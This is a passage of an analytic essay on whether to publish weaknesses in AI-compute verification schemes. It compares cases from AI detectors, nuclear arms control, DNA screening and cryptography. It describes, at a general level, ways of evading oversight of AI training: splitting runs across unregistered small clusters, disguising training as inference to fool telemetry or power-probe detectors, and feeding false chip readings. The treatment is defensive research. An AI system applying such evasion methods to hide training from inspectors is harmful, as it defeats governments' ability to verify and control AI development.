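In zero-knowledge warhead verification, only the host's preload and the inspectors' random choice need to be secret. The inspectors choose only after the host has prepared the detectors, much as Cankaya's verifier chooses records only after the prover has committed to them. Goldston favours developing the equipment jointly, so that when it arrives the other side will "know what it's supposed to be", according to the American Physical Society article *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

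Openness between rivals can weaken an inspection. Some warhead inspections check only a few agreed properties, such as whether an object contains more than a minimum mass of plutonium. Once the two sides have agreed on the minimum, the host knows exactly how much plutonium it could remove without detection. Glaser and colleagues report that governments have nevertheless preferred this approach so far, largely because it can avoid using classified objects and so exposes fewer secrets.

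AI chips are harder to inspect than most radiation detectors. Cankaya's design partly avoids this problem by using passive glass components to split the light in the data centre's fibre-optic cables. Each government receives a copy of the signal and processes it on its own computers, so neither has to trust a chip that the other designed. Each would still have to let the other examine the splitters and the secure room where the checks take place, so neither could keep that part of the design secret.

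Domestic regulators have more freedom to keep tests secret than inspectors under a US-China agreement would. The law can require a company to accept a test whose content it hasn't seen, and the company can go to court if the regulator leaks its secrets, but no court has that kind of authority over both governments.

### When should a weakness stay secret?

A verifier gains little by hiding a weakness that engineers could soon repair. Publication may force it to double its inspections for a while, but p can return to 0.25 once the repair brings d back to 0.8. If no repair is possible, which is nearly the case for small clusters, the verifier has to pay for the extra inspections indefinitely or accept weaker deterrence.

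The number of groups that could discover the weakness independently matters just as much. Suppose each capable group has a 5% chance of finding it in any year. The chance that nobody has found it after five years is 77% with one such group and 8% with ten. An evader who finds it won't announce it, so a verifier could go on protecting a secret that an evader has known for years.

Secrecy also helps only if someone can use the information. Swire concludes that it suits armed forces because they can reliably tell who is on their side and have a chain of command that can improve defences. Disclosure works better when many outsiders need the information and there is no way to inform only the friendly ones. A verifier told privately about a gap could quietly send more inspectors there or ask an intelligence agency to watch it, even if nobody could close it.

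Many proposed rules have no such verifier. Someone who finds a flaw in Europe's checks on AI companies can tell the AI Office, and someone who finds a way around American chip export controls can tell the Commerce Department, but there is no inspectorate for Scher's restrictions on research. Telling a single government would also be risky if the rule were part of a treaty between rivals, because that government would learn how to cheat as well as how to catch cheats. A joint inspectorate could receive such reports for both sides, but they would have to create it first.

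The case for secrecy is weak for proposals that have not been implemented, such as Scher's and Cankaya's. It is much stronger for precise knowledge of what intelligence agencies can and cannot detect, because the agencies may be unable to remove their blind spots, few outsiders could identify them, and the agencies can use the knowledge without telling anyone.

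## What happened when weaknesses in AI verification were published?

MIRI's example agreement would require states to register every cluster of AI chips above a certain size. In April 2026 a MIRI researcher published a gap in that rule and a fix for it. A few months later the same researcher and a colleague published ways of disguising AI training that fooled their own detector, and the results of retraining the detector to recognise them. Both cases include figures from before and after the fix, so they give some idea of how much disclosure helps an evader, and for how long.

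### The missing memory limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Chips would count as one cluster if they shared a site, if the links between their servers carried more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they worked on the same job over any network.

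Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. Even on optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size would also take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which the agreement bans training. A lower limit would mean searching for clusters that are even harder to find. The researchers call their thresholds best guesses.

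They also knew that an evader might divide a training run among many small clusters. They wanted the limit to make this difficult, and their definition forbids it by counting chips that work on the same job as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an evader could keep every site below the registration limit and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of anything larger. The researcher, who had reviewed the published experiments on this kind of training and built a simulator to estimate how well it would work on a larger scale, concluded that the agreement had not dealt with the threat adequately.

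The repair added one condition, so a cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. In their notes, Scher and colleagues had judged memory less important than speed. MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

A state that badly wanted the model could probably afford to pay double. The extra sites may be a bigger problem, because each one could expose the network. If the original network had a 60% chance of staying hidden for as long as it was needed, and every site was equally and independently likely to give it away, a network with five times as many sites would have a 0.6^5, or about 8%, chance. Real sites would not be independent, since the same technicians might visit many of them, so the chance could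 fall by much less.

Besides the memory limit, MIRI's proposed agreement would have governments trace most existing chips at the start, protect whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites. MIRI thinks a secret network is highly unlikely to survive all of these measures. The estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller experiments, and nobody has tested them by looking for a hidden network.

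### Did the post help evaders?

Nine months earlier, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) had already described the risk that new training methods could make AI development harder to detect and to shut down. The post added that this threat was serious for this particular agreement, which might have drawn an evader's attention to it. But no government has signed the agreement, so there was no rule to evade, and the post included the repair along with the gap.

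MIRI published the post as a summary and invited readers to contact it to discuss the findings before the full report came out. In May, Rahman (2026) published the full analysis, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, with recommended countermeasures and a public simulator for policymakers and researchers.

This correction is better documented than any in the discussion of Cankaya's design, but it is weak evidence that publishing a proposal attracts corrections from strangers. The researcher worked with the people who wrote the agreement, and they had thanked the researcher for comments on an earlier version. The correction seems to have come mainly from a few months of dedicated research. Some of that research depended on other people's publications, including an article by Jaime Sevilla on training over the internet, so a field that kept such work private might have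 taken longer to notice the problem.

The correction would have been much harder if the agreement had been in force. The draft gives states 120 days to find and register all their covered clusters. The head of the proposed inspection body could change the size limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters that their owners had legally kept off the register. An evader who had read about the gap could use those months to move or hide chips.

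Before anyone signs a treaty, fixing a weakness only requires changing the wording, though even that fix can be incomplete. A nearly identical treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still has the old definition in *Article II*, without the memory limit.

### Five rounds against a training detector

Registering a cluster doesn't show what its owner is doing with it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a monitor could tell that a chip was training a model when the user was trying to hide it. The user might be a cloud customer renting chips or the owner of a data centre.

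Their detector reads nine measurements once a second that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It doesn't slow the chip down or read the model or the data. It can work because training takes about three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text, since the chip also has to calculate how to change the model.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 in disguise, and the rest were inference or work unrelated to AI, such as scientific computing and video processing. In each of five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained it on examples of them to produce a "hardened" detector. In the fifth round they played a white-box evader, who knows the detector's internal workings.

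Over the whole collection, the detector was right 98.2% of the time about whether a chip was training. But it had already been trained on other examples of the same disguises, and a real evader might invent a new one. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also tested the detector on each family of disguises after training it on everything else. Mean accuracy in these tests was 95.2%, or 92.2% with the white-box disguises included.

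The averages conceal large differences between rounds. In the table, each range covers the different disguises tried in that round.

| Round | General kind of disguise | Caught before retraining | Caught after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
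| 4, one chip | Combining earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Sharing the work between chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The 6% in the last row means that an evader who knew the detector escaped it up to 94% of the time. But in every round, once the detector had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

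The first row suggests that secrecy would have done little for the original detector. It had been trained only on honest work, and an evader with no access to its internals escaped it 94% of the time using one disguise. By the fourth round, an evader without that access escaped at most 29% of the time, but in the fifth, inside knowledge raised the figure back to 94%. Secrecy may therefore help a detector more after several rounds of attack than before them, which is a reason to do the early testing in the open.

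That comparison is rough because the same two researchers built the detector and the disguises. They knew the detector's weaknesses even in the rounds when their evader was not supposed to. An outsider without that knowledge might have done worse, but might also have thought of a disguise that the researchers didn't.

The detector also wrongly reported training in about 3% of the 30-second samples that contained none. If 10,000 chips were running only permitted work, checking each one once for 30 seconds would produce about 300 false alarms. The verifier can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more disguised training. A reader of Cankaya's draft had raised the same problem.

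### The cost of disclosure before and after retraining

The inspection game in "When does secrecy make verification stronger?" can be used to calculate how often checks are needed to deter violations at these detection rates. With the same gain of 1 and penalty of 4, the chance of a check (p) times the chance that it detects the violation (d) must be at least 0.2. The table takes d from Rahman and Tajdari's fifth round.

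| Situation | d | Checks needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Best white-box disguise, before retraining | 0.06 | No number is enough |
| New white-box disguise after retraining, harder family | 0.43 | p = 0.47 |
| New white-box disguise after retraining, easier family | 0.87 | p = 0.23 |
| Same disguise after retraining | 1 | p = 0.2 |

Until the verifier retrains the detector, even constant checking would not deter this evader unless governments raised the penalty from 4 to about 16. After retraining, the verifier would have to check at most a little more than twice as often as with a perfect detector. Most of the damage from disclosure therefore occurs between the evader learning about the weakness and the verifier retraining the detector.

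Retraining needn't take long, since all the runs in the study together used only about 117 hours of chip time. The verifier's main difficulty is learning that a new disguise exists. If a researcher publishes it, the verifier can record examples and retrain. A published disguise may therefore do less harm than one that only an evader knows, provided the verifier acts quickly.

Rival governments might struggle to act quickly. If the detector belonged to a joint inspection system, both would want to examine the new version before installing it, and a government that was cheating could find reasons to delay. They could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on how to test and approve updates.

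A verifier could also keep old readings, which take up little storage at nine numbers per second for each chip, and run the retrained detector on them. An evader who used a secret weakness would then risk getting caught years later if someone else published it. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test this, and it would deter only evaders who expected to still care about the penalty by then. Catching evaders late also wouldn't get rid of a forbidden model they had already built.

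They describe their fifth round as a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a company infiltrating the regulator and stealing its detector. Yet they released their own detector and the code for the disguises, and invited others to publish attacks that might defeat it. This makes sense if regulators treat the released detector as a prototype. Using it unchanged would give every evader white-box access, but first retraining it privately on further disguises would make it more like the hardened detector, which had changed since the evader studied it.

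Knowing the old detector remained useful after it was replaced, unlike knowing an old cryptographic key. One family of white-box disguises still escaped the new version more than half the time. The 43–87% range comes from only two families, with 11 variants between them, so another white-box evader might do better or worse. Rahman and Tajdari want more such rounds to find out whether resistance keeps improving.

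### A second team and a different sensor

Two other researchers, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), soon tested their own version of the hardest disguise against an external sensor in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Kulp also co-wrote the RAND paper on six layers of verification. The researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, supplied by Amodo, and measured the current 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. An inspector with such a probe wouldn't have to trust the chip's own reports.

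With no disguises, their detector distinguished between training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the detector on each disguise after retraining it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the hardest one 48–88% of the time, depending on the AI model, up from 30–74% before retraining.

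Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the brief trace left when training updates a model. This raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%, but also caused some extra false alarms. A published weakness can therefore lead another team to a repair within months. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the 98% is weak evidence that it would detect a new one, and they don't present their four disguises as a comprehensive attack. Without the rule, the external probe may not be much better than Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which caught its hardest unseen disguise 43% of the time, though the two tests used different recordings.

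The experiment also found that the disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which the detection rates don't reflect. A training run that would normally take 100 days would therefore take between 139 and 326, and the evader would have to stay hidden throughout or use more chips. Someone racing a rival might decide that a model delivered so late was not worth the risk. In the inspection game, the slowdown lowers the gain from cheating, so the verifier can tolerate a somewhat weaker detector.

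Gargiulo and Kulp released all 1,610 recordings, 680 of them disguised, partly so that others could develop stronger evasion methods. Anyone can use the recordings to train a detector, including an evader, who can then practise against it in private. However, recordings from one chip may be a poor guide to an inspector's equipment elsewhere.

It is easier to tell that a chip is training than to show that it did no hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated, from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, that in the worst case power readings alone could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A test schedule actually hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Further checks and assumptions lowered the limit to 0.059 times that capacity, but one of them requires the verifier to know the chip's operating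 speed, which no current method can reliably establish.

### Weaknesses that retraining cannot repair

Rahman and Tajdari's results all assume that the readings are genuine. A data-centre owner who controls the chip's software might be able to send the verifier false readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no amount of retraining would help against this. The remedy is to protect the detector itself and to use hardware that protects the readings from when the chip takes them until they reach the verifier.

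Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it could take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that withstand a capable state that wants to defeat them but fears getting caught. Old chips would then need to be modified or replaced. A published flaw in these protections could therefore remain unfixed far longer than one that retraining can fix. With an external probe, inspectors wouldn't need to trust the chip, but they would need access to the building and a way to stop the owner from tampering with the probe.

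Rahman and Tajdari also tested a narrow range of equipment. They used no more than eight chips at a time, all in a single machine and all made by Nvidia, whereas frontier models need thousands. They expect large training runs to be easier to recognise, because the chips have to exchange so much data. Their results with several chips support this, since the detector caught all four families of multi-chip disguise at least 99.6% of the time, even when the disguise was new to it. But those evaders had no inside knowledge of the detector, and the researchers tested only disguises written with standard AI software, while a state could pay engineers to write its own.

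None of these studies observed a real evader. The experiments measure how well people who understand a detector can evade it, not how much reading a paper would help them. The 94% escape rate came from researchers who had spent four rounds building the detector they were attacking. A small group with the released code might achieve much less, and a state might have found the same weakness without the code.

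## How have other fields published work that could help cheats?

Rahman and Tajdari had to act as the evader because nobody is yet known to be hiding AI training from a detector. People in arms control, biosecurity and computer security have more experience, having found weaknesses in checks that governments or companies relied on or were about to rely on. Some published nearly everything, and others told only a government.

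### Muffled nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to verify, because seismologists had to tell them apart from earthquakes. The following year Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND calculated that setting off an underground explosion in a large cavity might make its seismic signal about 300 times weaker.

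The Americans told the Soviets about the theory at the Geneva talks that November. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, presented it, and later recalled being embarrassed because it implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on a massive scale. Latter's team also published the theory in a scientific journal. When the United States tested it with a small nuclear explosion in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal, so the danger was real, but the reduction was several times smaller than the first calculation suggested.

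Soviet physicists could probably have worked out the theory themselves, so hearing it from Bethe can't have helped them much. The theory had more effect on the negotiations, because opponents of a complete ban could now point to a specific way of cheating. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, mainly because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and a treaty banning all tests took until 1996. Scher's impact statement doesn't mention this kind of harm. Publishing a weakness can help people who oppose an agreement as well as people who plan to break it, though helping opponents is harmful only if they exaggerate the weakness.

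The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) discussed evasion just as openly. The council's committee judged that, apart from tests too small to detect, only two methods deserved serious discussion: muffling the explosion, and hiding it among mining explosions. Better monitoring since 2002 had made both harder. Across most of the northern hemisphere's land, a tester who wanted to hold the chance of detection to 10% would have to keep even a perfectly muffled explosion below one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb. The report also includes an appendix on evasive underground testing, which anyone can read online.

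The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists the locations of its 321 monitoring stations. The US government keeps secret how well its satellites and sensors perform, so an evader who studied the public network would still not know the full risk of being caught. The treaty has never entered into force, but the stations already operate, and they detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Nobody is publicly known to have hidden a test by muffling the explosion, although a successful attempt would leave no public evidence.

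The political argument continued after the 2012 report. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012), a discussion hosted by the conservative Heritage Foundation, sets out the doubts of defence experts who disagreed with the treaty's supporters about what the report meant. But publishing the technical evidence had at least given both sides the same figures to argue about.

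AI verifiers have two disadvantages that seismologists don't. A seismometer can detect an explosion in another country without that country's permission, while a network tap or power probe has to be installed in the prover's building. The physics of muffling an explosion has also stayed the same since 1959, so every improvement in seismology has made muffled tests easier to detect, whereas better AI algorithms keep shrinking the project that verifiers have to find.

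### Did American disclosure help India hide its 1998 tests?

India's nuclear tests are a rarer case, in which an evader is known to have succeeded. In late 1995, US intelligence agencies detected preparations for a test at Pokhran, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*. Analysts had seen the activity in satellite images, and the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, demanded that India stop (Clark 2021). India did not test that winter, but in May 1998 it carried out five tests that took the United States by surprise.

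The popular explanation is that India learned what to hide when American officials showed it their satellite evidence in 1995. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, partly supports this account, concluding that India learned from 1995 and earlier episodes and concealed its later preparations much better. But that conclusion doesn't show how much India learned from the American evidence and how much it learned simply from getting caught.

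India had other ways to learn about the surveillance. American newspapers had reported the preparations in December 1995, according to Geospatial World, so Indian officials would have known that the site was being watched even if Wisner had shown them nothing. Anyone can calculate when a satellite will pass over a region, as The Week (2018) points out in its account of the tests. The weather also helped, because activity at the site stood out less in infrared images in the heat of May than on cold winter nights.

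The Americans also made mistakes. The National Security Archive says satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a history website, blames reduced analysis of Pokhran images and greater Indian stealth. It says the only analyst assigned to the site noticed suspicious activity six hours before the tests and was waiting for someone to review the finding when India announced them.

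*India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998), an Associated Press report from that month, gives a different account. Intelligence officials said that recent images had shown nothing unusual, so none of the analysts responsible for India were on alert that night. If the officials were right, concealment explains much of the failure, but if the images showed preparations that nobody examined, staffing was the bigger problem. Both explanations could be partly true, because activity on the final morning may have been much easier to see than the weeks of work before it.

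There is therefore good evidence that India learned from getting caught, but little sign that it learned anything more from the American evidence. The first point alone matters for verification, because enforcing a rule can expose a secret method of detection. A verifier who accuses a state of cheating reveals that it has some way of knowing, and the state will try to work out what it is. The United States may still have gained some delay by protesting, since the tests came 29 months later.

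The case is a poor guide to publishing research proposals. American officials revealed to the government responsible what a working intelligence system had seen at one site. Scher's catalogue contains no such intelligence. The closest equivalent would be an inspectorate confronting a state about a hidden data centre and deciding how much of its evidence to show.

### What nuclear inspectors publish and what they keep confidential

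The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has routinely had to decide whether to publish information that could help cheats since it began inspecting civilian nuclear material. It publishes its general detection goals. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that amount within a month if the material is fresh rather than in spent fuel.

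These figures are goals for planning inspections, and inspectors still follow up smaller discrepancies, though a state might take the figures as permission to divert slightly less. Publishing them lets outsiders check whether the goals are sensible and whether inspectors can meet them. Critics at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that the quantities should be one-eighth as large, but the IAEA has kept them.

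In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned whether inspectors could meet even the existing goal at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measurements of the total are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can't remove it by counting more carefully, so they also use cameras, seals and continuous monitoring to check that nobody has moved the material. Miller could make this criticism because the IAEA had published a number to compare with the measurement error.

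However, the IAEA keeps most information about particular sites confidential, including plant designs and the arrangements for inspecting each plant. Under the model agreement that governments negotiated in the early 1970s, it may not publish what it learns in a state, except for some summary information that its board and the states concerned agree to release. It publishes its overall conclusions each year, but only governments receive the detailed report.

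Most of this confidentiality protects the state being inspected. It covers the state's commercial secrets, which makes the state more willing to accept inspections. The state already knows the layout of its own plant, and it negotiates where inspectors may put their cameras. The main things inspectors hide from it are the timing of random inspections and any intelligence from other governments.

Anyone could have found the gap behind the system's biggest failure by reading the rules. Routine inspections concentrated on the material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA's members didn't agree a model for broader inspection rights, the Additional Protocol, until 1997. It binds only the states that accept it, and some still haven't.

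An AI inspectorate could divide information in a similar way, publishing its detection goals and keeping site details confidential. But its goals would go out of date much faster, because the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics. The IAEA's practice also offers little guidance to researchers such as Scher, who have no confidential site information to protect.

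### Repairing DNA screening before publication

In biosecurity, researchers recently repaired a weakness before announcing it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences that could produce toxins or dangerous viruses. In late 2023 a Microsoft-led team began testing whether AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software no longer recognised them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported that existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions.

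The team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins. On the redesigned versions, two of the four tools did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most of them through, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. The worst tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins.

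| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original proteins | Nearly all flagged | Not the target of the repair |
| AI-redesigned proteins | One tool missed more than 75% | About 3% missed |

The overall figure of 3% comes from Science News. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) also reports that each version of the software still missed a few percent. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked.

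Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, describes the process in the company's *When AI Meets Biology*. The researchers told a small group at a workshop, then worked in confidence for 10 months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fixes. The paper came out about two years after the project began.

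Follow-up tests suggest that the repair helps beyond the examples that prompted it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the four repaired tools against another kind of disguise. Two performed well without changes. Of the others, one missed too many harmful sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but updated versions of both did better. They also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may struggle to produce a protein that both works and evades the updated software.

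They don't expect the repair to last. If AI design tools become much better, software that checks for similarity to known dangers will stop working, and no replacement is ready. Schneier is also pessimistic about this arms race. The repair gave defenders time, as retraining did for Rahman and Tajdari's detector, but they will have to keep making repairs.

Repairs also can't help where nobody screens. An open letter published by the biotechnology news outlet GEN calls on American lawmakers to make screening mandatory. There may be very few attackers, though. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. A state that wanted a powerful AI model would have a much stronger reason to cheat, so AI verifiers probably can't count on so few attempts.

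The repair was quick because the weakness was in a few pieces of software whose developers all wanted to fix it. A joint US-Chinese detector might have only two owners, but an owner that was cheating would prefer to keep the flaw.

### Tiered access in practice

After the repairs were in place, the Microsoft team still had to decide what to publish, because its data and methods might help someone find another weakness. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint.

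*Science* rejected the first submission because the missing details made the description too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Horvitz was not surprised, since the omissions were meant to prevent some people from reproducing the designs.

The team and the journal then agreed on tiered access. Anyone can read the general result in the paper, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. The material is divided by hazard level, so a reader who needs one dataset doesn't automatically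 get the software that produced it.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material when the risk has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Microsoft believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues used IBBIS again for the data from their follow-up study.

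Tiered access solved the journal's problem by letting other scientists check the work without making the details public. But somebody has to fund and maintain the committee for years, and legitimate researchers without a recognised employer may find it hard to get access. There is no public information yet on how many requests IBBIS has refused, or whether anyone has leaked the material.

The scheme relies on the committee being able to tell legitimate scientists from likely wrongdoers, which is reasonable when the main worry is an individual or a terrorist group. It would work less well if the likely evader were a government, because a state with a covert AI project could have real researchers with excellent credentials apply. Refusing everyone from that country would exclude the other party to the negotiation.

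### Disclosure deadlines in software

Horvitz's team took the idea of fixing a flaw before publishing it from computer security, where it is called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and the finder publishes the details once users can install the fix. The finder usually sets a deadline for the fix. The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports in the United States since 1988, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

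The deadline matters because the maker might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed. Users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and an attacker may already have found it. A fixed publication date gives the maker time to act without letting it keep the flaw secret forever.

A partial announcement can reveal more than its author intends. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Many companies secretly prepared repairs and released them on the same day in July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate and planned to give the details a month later. But within two weeks, a skilled outsider had guessed the main idea from knowing that a flaw existed and roughly where it was, and a security company had accidentally confirmed the guess.

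By the time the details leaked, most organisations had received some warning and could install the fix, though many hadn't. The leak would have been far more dangerous if Kaminsky had announced the flaw before a fix existed.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Two AI companies recently faced a harder version of Kaminsky's problem, because the weaknesses they found were mathematical and no software patch could remove them. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA nevertheless urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to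 resist quantum computers.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they disclosed that the weaknesses have always existed and don't affect the new American post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

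Everyone who uses the affected algorithms will have to replace them, which is slower than installing a patch, but replacements already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has kept its timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to switch their highest-priority systems, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The agency says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Replacing the algorithms can't protect old messages that an adversary has recorded and may decrypt later.

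Withholding the details made the warning harder to understand. Anthropic had published unrelated research on a theoretical quantum attack on the newer standards two days before the warning, and the NSA didn't say whether the two were connected. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

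Outsiders also can't check most of what the companies said. The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did confirm that the discovery was new and valid, and said it concerned algorithms now in use. But the agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms either.

The secret may not last until everyone has switched. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the Financial Times linked the companies to the government's warning two days before they confirmed it. More importantly, two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, so a third may find them too. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside America are also doing research. By making their announcement, they have also told every capable rival that there are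 weaknesses to find.

A longer delay makes it much more likely that someone will find the weakness. In the example from "When does secrecy make verification stronger?", ten groups each have a 5% chance per year of finding it. At that rate, the chance that nobody finds it is about 65% over the 10 months that the DNA team worked in confidence, but only 13% over four years. The true rate for cryptography is unknown and could be much higher, since AI models can search so quickly.

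Telling one government about a weakness has another drawback. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks other countries' codes, so it benefits from knowing about a weakness that those countries are unaware of.

Anthropic had been far more open in July about different results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production. Publishing the HAWK attack warned people not to adopt the scheme as it stood, and no existing users had to rush to replace it.

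### Who could repair the weakness, and how soon?

These cases differ most in whether somebody could act on a private warning.

| Weakness | Could anyone repair it? | Who | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffled nuclear tests | Partly, with better monitoring | Governments and seismologists | Decades |
| Satellite monitoring of Pokhran | Partly, with more analysis | The US government | Probably months |
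| Inspectors' focus on declared nuclear material | Partly, with broader inspection rights | Each government that accepts them | Six years to agree the text, longer to adopt |
| DNA screening | Largely, for now | Screening software developers | Within about two years |
| Cryptography in current use | Yes, by replacing the algorithms | Everyone who uses them | Months to years |

The DNA team and the AI companies both had good reason to delay publishing the details. They knew whom to tell, those people could act on the problem, and each month of secrecy gave them more time to do so. The DNA team also had a clear point at which it could publish, once companies had adopted the repairs. The AI companies' joint statement gives no date for releasing the withheld cryptographic methods.

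Scientists and diplomats openly discussed muffled nuclear tests, although nobody could quickly solve the problem. The argument for keeping weaknesses secret when they are hard to repair had less force here because the Soviet Union could have discovered the method for itself. Keeping the method out of the talks would have hidden it mainly from the people deciding how many monitoring stations and inspections a treaty needed. The same reasoning applies to the difficulty of finding small AI clusters.

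Most AI verification proposals, including Scher's, have no deployed system to patch yet. If disclosure of a flaw had to wait for a repair, the delay would have no clear end, and engineers might build the flaw into real equipment in the meantime. HAWK is a closer precedent than the December weaknesses, because researchers could still change or reject the design before anyone depended on it.

However, some parts of a future verification system are already in use. Several proposals rely on security features in chips that Nvidia has sold in large numbers. A flaw in one of those features could expose current customers and weaken a future treaty, and Nvidia could start working on a fix as soon as someone reported it. A researcher who finds such a flaw can therefore use ordinary coordinated disclosure now, before the treaty exists.

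## What do authors do now, and what publication rules are available?

Most papers on AI verification describe designs that nobody uses yet, so there is no vendor to tell about a flaw, as there is with a chip that Nvidia already sells, and authors decide largely by themselves how much to publish. The usual place to explain that decision is the impact statement, but what authors write there varies widely.

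### Six papers compared

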